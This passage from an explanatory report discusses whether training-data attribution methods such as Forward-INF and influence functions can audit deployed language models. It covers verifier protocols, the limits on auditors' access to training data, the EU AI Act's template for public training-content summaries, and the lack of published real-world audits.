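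A company could submit scores from a forward-pass method, but the verifier would compare them with the best possible scores, not with other fast estimates, so an honest company could fail the check if its method were too inaccurate. Forward-INF's scores would first need converting to the right scale, perhaps by fitting them to the outputs of a few retrained models.

The most demanding requirement is that the prover and verifier share the training set. The protocol assumes, without checking, that the deployed model was trained on this set.

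### Access to the training data

None of the methods can score an example that the investigator doesn't have. Developers of most open-weight models, including Llama and DeepSeek, publish the weights but not the training data. OLMo and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 are exceptions.

An auditor who has a text also cannot use its score to show that the model was trained on it, because Forward-INF returns a score for any text, whether or not it was in the training set. If the novelist who suspects a chatbot of learning from her books gained access to its weights, a high score for one of her chapters would show that the chapter and the chatbot's answer are related inside the model, but not that the developer had used the chapter.

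The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must use, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". The form begins with the provider, the model, the types of data, such as text or images, and the total size of the training data. It also includes links to earlier versions of the summary.

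Most of the detail in the European Commission's disclosure template concerns data sources. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025), providers name large datasets individually but may describe smaller ones together. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time! EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*, they also list the top 10% of domains from which they collected text and images, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

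Pinsent Masons, a law firm, adds that the summary must cover every stage of training. Providers need only give a general description of private datasets obtained from third parties, other than those licensed from rightsholders, unless the public already knows about a dataset or the provider chooses to name it.

The summary doesn't list individual examples because the law doesn't require that much detail. In slides about the draft template, the EU AI Office (2025) cites a recital of the AI Act under which the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. The aim is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights while protecting the provider's trade secrets. A list of every document would reveal how a developer chose its data, which is one of the things competitors most want to know.

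A newspaper could use the summary to learn that a developer had collected a lot of content from its website, and could then ask for payment or start legal proceedings. The summary would not show which articles the developer took. An auditor could use it to decide where to look, but it contains no text that an attribution method could run through a model.

A developer could keep its data private and run the attribution itself, publishing only scores or the names of sources. Contributors would have to trust the developer, and they couldn't use Karchmer and colleagues' protocol because they lack the training set. An independent auditor with confidential access to the data could run the checks if it also had enough computing power to retrain the models.

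### Use outside research

There appears to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 of a developer or independent auditor using a forward-pass method to investigate a deployed model. Pan and colleagues came closest by testing OpenAI's models, but they were researchers looking for examples they had planted.

In 2023, researchers ran influence functions, a gradient method, on larger language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Academic groups have since used the functions to look for the sources of biased or harmful answers. These studies, like *Follow the Gradient*, were research rather than audits that determined what a company deleted, paid or released. OLMoTrace is closer to an everyday tool, but it only searches for matching text.

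Developers may use attribution privately, since they have the weights and the data and benefit from finding examples that make a model worse. They have less reason to publish the results, which could reveal their sources and support copyright claims against them. The lack of published audits is therefore weak evidence about what companies do internally, but it leaves outsiders with no record of how well these methods work on a real case.
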